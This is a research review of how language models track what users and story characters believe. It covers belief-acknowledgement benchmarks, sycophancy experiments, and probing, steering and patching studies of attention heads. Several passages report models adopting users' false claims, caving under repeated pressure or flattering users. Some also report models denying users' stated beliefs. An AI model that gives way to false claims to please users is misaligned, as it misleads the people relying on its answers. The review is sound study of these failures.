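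| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

The Llama 3.3 figure is close to the 94.2% in the published KaBLE paper, so the original result seems to replicate. But not every model fails this way. Two models released before 2026 almost never made the error, while a newer Qwen model made it two times in three. Models can also avoid the error and still judge facts. On separate samples of KaBLE questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 97.4% when asked whether the user believed a sentence and 90.6% when asked whether the sentence was true.

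These models, then, were mostly answering a different question when they said "No, you don't believe that", and one line of instruction recovered much of the missing accuracy. This is good evidence that they can represent a user's false belief at least to some extent, but weaker evidence that they do it well. The correct answer in KaBLE's first-person belief template is always "yes", so an instruction that only made models more inclined to say "yes" would also raise their scores. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for "yes".

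The same problem affects the third-person results. Even in the templates where James believes something and Mary does not, the question is always about James, so a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%. KaBLE would be more informative if it also included questions about whether Mary believes the sentence, just as false-belief stories need true-belief controls.

Results on another KaBLE template, "Do I *really* believe that p?", are harder to explain away. The scoring accepts "undeterminable" as well as "yes", since nobody can be sure how sincere a speaker is, yet Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs dropped from 94.2% to 63.6%. More than a third of the time, it apparently told users that they did not really believe what they had just said they believed. The word "really" may have made the model even more inclined to check the facts, but a person who clearly understood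 what the user thought would be unlikely to answer this way.

The need for a reminder is also a limitation. Users won't normally tell an assistant to keep their beliefs separate from the facts, and a tutor who can identify a student's misconception only after such an instruction is likely to miss many of them. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, the models have some literal theory of mind about users but do not reliably use it. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models or multi-turn conversations, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in the chatbots most people now use.

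### A user who was right about the Nobel Prize

Correcting a user is often useful, even when they asked a slightly different question, but only if the correction is right. In one case from the 2024 preprint, a user stated a true belief about a recent Nobel Prize, and the model failed to acknowledge it because its information was out of date. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with new facts, where models rely on old knowledge instead of recognising what the user has said.

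The Nobel case resembles ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Maduro. Capable models usually recognise KaBLE's false sentences as false, so in nearly all of its questions, an error could come either from the sentence being false or from the model disagreeing with the user. In the Nobel case, the model disagreed with the user even though the sentence was true. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it fits the fact-checking explanation, because a model can only check a sentence against what it has learned.

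KaBLE is also weak evidence about unusual beliefs in general. The researchers made the false sentences by altering true ones, so many are probably mistakes that hardly anyone makes, such as the one about a Buddhist Holy Land. People with real misconceptions tend to have reasons for them, related beliefs and a community that shares them. Models may recognise such misconceptions more easily, or may be more likely to correct them.

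### Separating sycophancy from evidence

A model that always acknowledged its users' beliefs could still make the opposite error and adopt them. The usual test for sycophancy is to ask a question with and without the user's opinion, and count how often adding the opinion moves the answer towards it. But an opinion can also be evidence. If a user who has watched a negotiation says it will probably end in a deal, a sensible listener who doesn't know the outcome should become somewhat more confident that it will.

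In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects. They asked six models for probabilities on uncertain questions: how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each question came in three versions. One gave no opinion, one said a named third party believed in a certain outcome, and one replaced the name with "I".

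If a third party's opinion and the user's are equally good evidence, they should move the model equally far. Any additional movement for the user is what Atwell and colleagues count as the user-specific part of sycophancy. They measure it as a change in log odds:

change = log(P_user / (1 − P_user)) − log(P_third / (1 − P_third))

P_user is the model's probability for the outcome when the user believes in it, and P_third is its probability when someone else does. With natural logarithms, a change of 1.16 would move a model from 50% to about 76%, and a change of 0.07 to about 52%.

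| Model | Shift from no opinion to a third party's | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than a stranger's, but the difference varied greatly between models. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, so the usual test would have greatly overstated how much it deferred to the user specifically. The smallest Llama model ignored the stranger's opinion but shifted a lot toward the user's. The size of the shift depends on the method, though. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, that model's user-specific shift was only 0.35.

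One weakness of the comparison is that "Olivia believes" and "I believe" may not be equally good evidence. A user asking about a conversation might have taken part in it, while the model knows nothing about Olivia, so it could be reasonable to give the user's belief more weight. Atwell and colleagues also worry about the opposite problem, that mentioning only one stranger's opinion may hint that the user shares it. In that case, some of the shift in the first column is sycophancy too.

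They also checked whether each model's final probability followed from its other answers. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a negotiation ends in a deal. It then considers a new piece of evidence, which it expects with 60% probability if there will be a deal and 20% if there won't. By Bayes' rule, its probability of a deal should rise to

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 67%

If the model had already gone too far, to 75%, moving to 85% in response to a user's optimism would increase its error. If it had stopped at 55%, the same ten-point increase would bring it almost exactly to the right number. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy made models that overreacted to evidence less accurate by this standard, and often made those that underreacted more accurate, though only by accident. A test that measures only whether answers improve would therefore miss some sycophancy.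 Their standard also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, which is more appropriate for an uninformed user than an informed one.

Training the smallest Llama model on its most consistent answers cut its user-specific shift from 1.16 to 0.12, but its shift towards third parties' opinions rose from close to zero to 0.66. The model now treated users' and third parties' opinions much more alike, but it still moved towards unsupported opinions.

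### Is sycophancy just ordinary updating?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers have focused too much on the user. Models routinely revise their answers in response to information in a conversation, and they should. They see factual sycophancy (adopting a user's false factual claim) as largely the result of models giving an unsupported claim too much weight when they make these revisions.

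The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. Claims from experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed the models far more often than claims from users. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

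If the models were flattering the user, they would probably behave differently when the user wouldn't see the answer. So Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions.

This is good evidence that the models were not calculating how to win approval in that conversation. It is weaker evidence of where the tendency came from. Human raters, and the automated systems that learn to imitate them, prefer replies that affirm the user, and training on these preferences could teach models a habit of agreeing that persists when the user is absent. A 2026 *Nature* study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, which is easier to explain if social training plays some part.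 The user also still had more influence than a neutral third party who made the same unsupported claim, as in BASIL.

So the updating account probably explains much factual sycophancy, but it doesn't replace the older explanation and may not extend to other kinds of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that excessive praise for a user's work, or excessive validation of a user's moral views, depends on the same internal mechanism as factual sycophancy.

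A further comparison is relevant to users who are right. Half of its questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and the added claim supported the correct answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

On a typical sycophancy test, Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also usually kept its answer when an apparently reliable source contradicted it, even when the source was correct. Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar side effect, although they mentioned only the user. The more an instruction reduced deference to users, the more it tended to reduce deference to good sources (a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models). Removing a small number of weights involved in sycophancy from two open-weight models also reduced deference to both.

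A developer who judged models only by how rarely they adopt false claims could therefore end up with one that handles the Nobel and Maduro cases badly. Users in those cases need the model to recognise their belief, allow for the possibility that its own information may be old, and look for evidence, rather than simply defer to them or stick to its original answer.

### Users who repeat themselves

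These experiments each involve one claim or one challenge, but someone with a firm belief may return to it many times. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* examined seven models and found weaknesses that one-off questions can miss. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports that the researchers repeated the same false statement within a conversation, and gives the example of a user insisting that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the falsehood.

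These rates are per response, so the risk over a long conversation can be much higher. If responses were independent, a model that gave way 12.3% of the time would do so at least once in about 73% of ten-response conversations. At the lowest rate, the figure would be under 1%. Real responses are not independent, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Such a model has not been persuaded in any ordinary sense, but a user who ends the conversation just after it accepts the statement will still leave with its agreement.

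A user can imply a false claim without stating it. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots about films with questions such as "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?", whether or not the film had one. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time after these subtle prompts. ChatGPT and Grok resisted moderately well, and Claude resisted best. These rates are much higher than those for the square, perhaps because a model can easily check the number of sides but may not remember every scene in a film. The question also takes the scene for granted instead of presenting it as a belief to examine.

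Models also gave way on climate change, a subject on which many people hold firm false beliefs. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a report that UNESCO and University College London released in November 2026. The researchers challenged fifteen models on climate questions they had answered correctly. All fifteen abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report gives no results by model for this experiment. Illingworth then tried disagreement, false claims of expertise and invented evidence on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way.

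In each of these studies, researchers pressured the model towards something false, so a model that never changed its mind would have got a perfect score, just as a program that always says "yes" would on KaBLE's belief questions. To tell good judgement from stubbornness, researchers would also have to push back when the model is wrong, as Shapira and colleagues did.

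## How do models keep a person's belief apart from the facts internally?

A model that adopts a user's false belief, or denies that the user holds it, has mixed up the belief and the facts. Behavioural tests measure how often this happens, but researchers have to study the model's activations to find out what goes wrong inside it.

### Reading beliefs with probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not the other. The researchers added a statement to each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and labelled it both for whether it was true and for whether Noor believed it.

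They then trained a separate probe for each attention head and each label. If x is the list of numbers a head outputs, the probe computes

P(label = true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Such a probe can only draw a straight boundary between two groups of activations, so it succeeds only if the model lays the information out simply.

The activations of many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Activations from most heads predicted whether Noor believed it no better than chance, but those from a group in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Mistral answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly, so its activations held information about Noor's belief that its answers often didn't reflect.

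*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to twelve models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the facts from even the smallest model's activations with 95% accuracy. This may have been easy, since in a story like Noor's the true answer is also the last drink mentioned. The character's belief was harder to read, with probes reaching about 80% accuracy on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only about 60% on a Pythia model of similar size. Fine-tuning the models as assistants improved accuracy most for the smaller ones, by up to 29 percentage points.

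Shuffling the labels reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, which suggests that they were not just memorising examples. But accuracy on the character's belief depended on wording. It fell when ten random tokens came before the statement or when there was an irrelevant second statement. Accuracy on the facts stayed at about 95% or above.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, for example, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 3 model factual questions, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and trained probes to detect when the model gave up a correct answer. Probes on the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, were up to 97.3% accurate.

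The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. If the model had been using what these probes read, pushing its activations away from sycophancy should have made it more accurate after the user's challenge. Instead, its accuracy fell from 42.6% to 39.6%, while a random direction raised it to 45.1%. Steering the attention heads raised it to 53.6%.

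Zhu and colleagues also tried steering Mistral's activations. Pushing them towards "Noor believes this" made little difference. Pushing them in a direction that represented "Noor believes this and it is false" raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. Mistral got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%.

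On a similar DeepSeek model, the same method raised false-belief accuracy from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories the model got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering mainly made this model attribute false beliefs more often, whether or not the character had one. Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler steering method and got larger gains, including in the share of stories with both versions right. Their results and Mistral's are reasonable evidence that these models' answers depend partly on internal information about the character's belief, but they don't show how a model works out what a particular character believes.

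### How a model looks up a character's belief

Researchers use activation patching to study how models keep a person's belief apart from the facts. They run a model on two texts that differ in a known way, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this to Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. If someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model appears to answer as follows:

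1. It tags Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and tags Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. The tags record only the order of appearance.
2. It copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", next to the tag "second drink".
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads find the earlier position with matching tags and bring back "second drink".
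4. Heads in later layers use "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and bring that back as the answer.

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. Because the question comes after the story, the model stores information in labelled places as it processes the story, then retrieves the information needed to answer.

The best evidence comes from copying activations from one story into another, which made the model give an answer that was wrong for both. In the second story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original one. When they did this anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Neither story suggests that Carla's cup contains beer, but beer is the first drink in the original, so the copied activations must have meant something like "the first drink". When they did it after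 layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already looked up the word.

When a sentence in the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to add her actions to what Bob knows. Patching in the activations for that sentence and the question changed the model's answer about Bob's belief from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

Prakash and colleagues tested 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so their study explains how the model succeeds but doesn't measure how often. In these stories, Bob may not know what is in the cup, but he never has a false belief about it, because nobody changes its contents after he has seen them. The researchers report that the mechanism also works in the collection Noor's story comes from, where characters do hold false beliefs.

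### Storing a value and choosing a perspective

Suppose a text states that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". One plausible guess is that the model stores "blue" labeled as belief and "red" labeled as reality, then checks the labels when it answers.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, searched three families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for a small part of the activations that controlled which colour a model gave for Anna's belief. Replacing that part with its counterpart from another text made the model answer with the other text's colour. The replacement also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87–95% of its effect on the belief question, which the part was trained for. This part, which they call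 the value slot, therefore holds a colour without specifying whose view it is.

Another part, the router, acts at the end of the question and determines whose view the model reports. To isolate it, the researchers took activations from a text that stated a belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied them into a question that the model would have answered with the real colour. The model then answered with the colour Anna believed the object to be. It never answered with the colour from the other text, so the copied activations made the model answer from the belief but did not carry a particular colour.

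One router selects the person's belief, and a separate router selects reality. Removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on factual questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

Anna's belief can reach the value slot either because the text states it or because the model infers it from what she saw. Steele and colleagues attribute the inference to a lookback of the kind Prakash's team described. Changing which painter a character had seen changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the character could see left the answer unchanged at least 95% of the time. Users usually state their beliefs, so stated beliefs are probably more relevant to assistants than inferred ones.

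The study also found that a probe at the colour word could identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause, but the part of the activations there that controlled the answer did not differ between the two. A researcher using only the probe would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

When the question began "The cup is", without specifying a perspective, the models usually gave the real colour. An assistant should treat a user's false belief the same way, keeping it available for questions about the user and answering other questions from the facts. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same team's companion paper, reports that models handle fictional, counterfactual and past situations in the same way.

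### When the model must remember the facts

The story about the cup gives both the belief and the truth. When an assistant talks to a mistaken user, it normally has to draw the truth from what it learned in training.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, examined whether models confuse a person's belief with the facts. Humans set the topic, and AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the hypotheses and ran the experiments. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. A model may wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final is, or New Jersey when asked where James believes it is. The agents found both errors in many model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude.

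They looked for the causes in Pythia 1B, a very small open model, by switching off attention heads. Without one head in layer 4, the model's accuracy about what people like James believed dropped from 86% to 34%, although it still got the facts right 71% of the time. Without three heads in later layers, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 21% on the facts but rose to 100% on the beliefs, probably because it was now answering "Los Angeles" to nearly every question.

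In this model, some heads help it report the stated belief, and others stop that belief from replacing the facts. If larger assistants work similarly, the two errors that KaBLE and sycophancy tests measure could come from an imbalance between the two groups. An intervention that strengthened only one group might fix one error but cause the other.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

None of this shows that the mechanisms are specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether models treat a false belief differently from other records that have gone out of date. They used three tasks:

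| Task | Out-of-date version | Up-to-date version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice look for the taco truck? | Alice sees it on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move it |
| Photograph: where does the photo show the truck? | The photographer takes the photo before the move | The photographer takes the photo after the move |
| Python: what does list `b` contain? | `b = a.copy()`, so `b` keeps its old value when `a` changes | `b = a`, so `b` changes along with `a` |

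The researchers wanted to separate heads that detect a mismatch between the record and the current state, which they call divergence, from heads that produce the answer. They wrote pairs of prompts in which either the divergence or the answer changed while the other stayed the same. In one such pair, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first prompt, and sees it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. She will look on Elm Avenue in both cases, but only the first prompt contains a divergence.

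They ran the model on both prompts and replaced one head's output at the end of the second prompt with the same head's output from the first. If the head carries only the answer, nothing should change, since both answers are Elm Avenue. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should move towards Juniper Lane, where the truck began in the second prompt. With J and E as the model's raw scores (logits) for the two streets, the effect of a head is

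effect = (J − E) after the swap − (J − E) before the swap

One study measured the effects of all 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B, a 48-layer model. The heads that detected divergence between a person's belief and the facts were mostly in layers 29–35. The heads that retrieved the answer, identified using pairs in which only the answer changed, were mostly in layers 36–46. The two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. When divergence and answer changed together, the pattern of effects was almost exactly the sum of the other two, with a correlation of 0.98.

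The earlier heads seem to direct the later heads' attention. When the researchers added a "false belief" direction to the activations just before the later heads, those heads shifted their attention from the truck's current location to its old one. Subtracting the direction from false-belief stories had the opposite effect.

They then compared the patterns across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same heads had proportional effects in both.

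| Tasks compared | Heads that detect divergence | Heads that retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The same heads could still perform different computations in each task despite the correlated patterns, so the researchers also steered one task with directions taken from another. On the belief stories, the direction from photographs worked slightly better than the one from beliefs, and the direction from Python code was 75% as effective. Transfer was weaker elsewhere. On photographs, for example, the Python direction had only 23% of the effect of the photograph direction. The tasks evidently share at least part of a mechanism.

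Sahin and colleagues suggest that their result fits with the lookback account, with divergence determining whether to retrieve the old value or the new one and a lookback then retrieving it. The divergence heads resemble Steele's routers, since both act at the end of the prompt and select between two stored values. All three teams worked with versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so researchers could check directly whether the teams found the same components.

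### Does a general mechanism count as theory of mind?

If a model tracks Alice's belief with the same attention heads that it uses for a photograph or a Python list, neither of which has a mind, one could argue that it is just keeping track of old information and has not attributed a belief to her. Humans may differ from models here. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that the brain has specialised machinery for reasoning about beliefs, though some dispute it.

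But theory of mind is an ability that can rest on general-purpose parts. Three-year-olds fail both the out-of-date photograph task and the Sally-Anne test, so children may also depend partly on something general. Butterfill and Apperly's argument that a creature could track beliefs without representing them *as* beliefs also applies here. The question about Alice requires one more step than the question about the photograph, because the model has to predict where she will go. Sahin and colleagues did not rule out that belief-specific parts contribute to that step.

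The mechanism therefore seems to be a real but limited part of theory of mind. Alice's belief in these stories is like a photograph, a single record that was accurate when she formed it, whereas many beliefs are false from the start. And if the model's own information is old, as in the Maduro case, a divergence signal could wrongly mark the user's belief as outdated.

Detecting that a belief is out of date also doesn't identify who holds it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) followed two families of models through training. The models generally learned to track the situation in a story before they could answer false-belief questions about it, as one would expect if the second ability builds on the first. But one model's answers about the character who moved the object, and so always knew where it was,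 still varied with what the other character knew. Sahin's team did not test stories in which the model must keep two people's outdated beliefs apart.

### Tracking what a user believes

Most of these experiments concern characters' beliefs, but Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, studied users' beliefs in a small test of one compressed 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another model played users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure of claims such as "the Great Wall of China is visible from space". These users revealed their view in the first message, discussed unrelated subjects for three to six turns, and then returned to the claim with a neutral question.

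A probe at the end of this question identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time on claims that weren't in its training data. A classifier that used only word counts scored 57.9%, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result. But right after the first message, the word-count classifier scored 86.4%, so the probe's 93.1% there is much less impressive.

Kamdar then stopped the last token from attending to the user's first message. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while the accuracy of a separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. The model seems to have retrieved the user's belief again when the subject returned, much as Llama did with the contents of Carla's cup.

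However, steering the model along the "user believes this" direction did not reliably change its replies. The probe therefore shows that information about the user's belief is available, but not that the model uses it to help. The directions for different claims also had little in common, so a model of this size may have no general direction for "the user believes this". *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports more success in changing what models have inferred about a user, including the user's intent.

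### How a user's opinion gets into the answer

Research on sycophancy provides better causal evidence about how models handle users' opinions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that copying activations at one critical layer between prompts with and without a user's opinion could suppress or induce sycophancy. The experiment identified the layer but not the components that carry the opinion.

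Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for those components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)". For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options, such as B and D, without giving an opinion. The model's answer then changed from D to B because B was now correct.

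In Llama 3.1 8B, patching in activations from the original prompt could undo the effect of the swapped letters only from layer 17 onwards, where the model selects its answer. The same patching began to undo the effect of the user's opinion at around layer 12, so information about the opinion had reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model selected an answer.

A small set of early attention heads encoded the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could identify the answer the user favoured, but could identify the correct answer only to a limited extent. Later heads encoded the answer the model was about to give. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophantic agreement and hardly affected its accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, more heads were involved.

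Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. So these heads respond to what the opinion means rather than just copying a letter. Only four of the ten were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". That question engaged other heads, which seem to suppress the model's original answer.

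In these cases, the model registers the user's opinion separately from its own answer, and sycophancy occurs when the opinion influences which answer it retrieves. It is less clear whether the early heads represent the opinion as something the user *believes*, since a hint from any source might have the same effect. One way to test this would be to switch those heads off and ask the model what the user thinks.

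Chen and colleagues also studied only users who were wrong. Switching off the opinion heads could make a model less likely to accept a correction from a user who is right, as happened with the interventions that Shapira and colleagues tested. Anyone who wants to use this method to reduce sycophancy should test for that side effect first.

A fix for sycophancy on factual questions may not work for opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on conversations where a model gave in to a false claim, then tested them on conversations where it abandoned a neutral position to agree with the user's opinion. They measured how often a probe ranks a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, where guessing scores 0.5. On Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored 0.91, nearly as high as one trained on opinions. On Llama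 3.1 8B, it scored 0.61, against 0.92 for the one trained on opinions. Whether the two kinds of sycophancy share an internal representation seems to vary by model.

### Small models and simple stories

Most of the models in these studies have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of the leading closed models. Mechanisms could change with scale. Steele's team found that models with 7 billion parameters could reliably infer a character's belief from what the character saw, but models with 3 billion could not.

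The patching studies examined models that answer immediately. A reasoning model can write "the user thinks X, but the evidence supports Y" and refer back to that sentence, so it may depend less on keeping the belief and the evidence apart in its activations.

The stories are very uniform. Sahin's team used three scenarios and one Python template, with a single change in each, and did not test the more varied stories on which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9%. Steele's stories used a handful of names and colours. The experiments closest to real disagreement, on the World Cup final and the Great Wall, used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

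## Can models represent beliefs that only a minority holds?

Most people in Sally's position would share her mistake, so a model can infer her belief from what anyone would think after missing the move. That method fails when someone believes something that most people in their position do not, whether the person is wrong or is right, like the user who knew about a recent Nobel Prize before the model had that information.

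### Populations and individuals

Researchers have tested whether models can reproduce how beliefs are distributed in a population, and whether they can infer what one person believes. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, if a model has only the information that 80% of a population holds view A and 20% holds view B, it can reproduce that split but cannot determine which view a particular person holds.

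| Strategy | Share predicted to hold A | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for people who hold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict A for everyone | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Predict A at random 80% of the time | 80% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 20% |

A model that always predicts the majority belief is more accurate than one that guesses randomly in proportion to how common each belief is, but it is wrong about every member of the minority. The random guesses match the population's split of beliefs on average, but they contain no information about who believes what.

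In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested both abilities with real survey answers. They gave two Claude and two Llama models the age, sex, education and similar details of people who had answered the US General Social Survey or the World Values Survey. For comparison, they built a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among other respondents with a similar profile.

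When the researchers asked for probabilities, the models came close to the actual spread of American opinion. But the best model only tied with the lookup table at predicting an individual American's answer; both were right about 59% of the time. On the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the lookup table was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%.

The lookup table had an advantage because it used thousands of real answers to the same questions. Demographic details also reveal only part of what a person believes, so no method could have done very well. The result shows that models cannot identify people with unusual views from their profiles, but models might still understand someone who had said what they think.

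### False consensus

People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, a bias psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the original 1977 study, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises, 504 Stanford undergraduates made choices in hypothetical situations and estimated how many of their peers would do the same. Students who chose an option gave higher estimates of its popularity than students who didn't. A chatbot with the same bias would assume that most people share its view, and might treat a user with a common opinion as an outlier.

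*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two open models on four of the original stories, with the models playing forty invented students. When the models could choose freely, they usually picked the same option every time, so the researchers told them which option they had chosen. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in groups. Claude estimated that 60% of people would prefer to work individually when told it had chosen that option, and 40% when told it had chosen group work. GPT-4's estimate was about 60% either way. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, generally less strongly than people do.

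These models are old. The experiment also assigned the choices to characters, so it shows that a position mentioned in the prompt can shift a model's estimate of public opinion, not that the model projects its own view onto the public. Some shift may be reasonable, because a person's own choice is some evidence, though weak, of what others would choose.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models project their own beliefs onto others. Models said whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. Projection would produce this pattern, but so would a model that agrees with common sense and correctly predicts that most people do too. A better test would use only statements on which the model and the majority disagree.

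There is some evidence that models can also predict what people believe about public opinion. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) concerns how much support people think exists, which can differ from actual support.

### Do simulated people conform too much?

A minority belief lasts only if its holders keep it after hearing from everyone else. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated a study of how people's beliefs change in a social network, replacing the participants with twelve open-weight models. They created a "digital twin" of each of 341 people from demographic details and a personality questionnaire. Each twin rated a claim about immigration or energy from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise its own.

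The twins' first ratings were already a poor match. Even for the best model, they had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ratings of the people they represented. To measure social influence, Proma and colleagues correlated two quantities across participants:

- the average rating of the peers a participant saw, minus the participant's first rating
- the participant's second rating, minus the first

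A high correlation means that participants moved towards their peers. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for eleven of the twelve models, reaching 0.55. Eight of those eleven differences were statistically significant.

However, some of this apparent conformity could come from unstable answers. The first rating is subtracted in both quantities, so an unusually low first rating raises both. Someone who rated the claim at random both times, without seeing anyone else's answer, would still produce a positive correlation. The researchers used a setting that makes models' answers more varied, which could add to the problem, though the models could see their earlier ratings. A control in which the twins rated the claim twice without seeing peers' answers would show how much of the effect is social.

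In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also found that simulations go wrong before any social influence begins. None of their six models reproduced the initial opinions of 391 British participants, and adding demographic and personality details did not consistently help. They conclude that simulations of changing opinions are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions.

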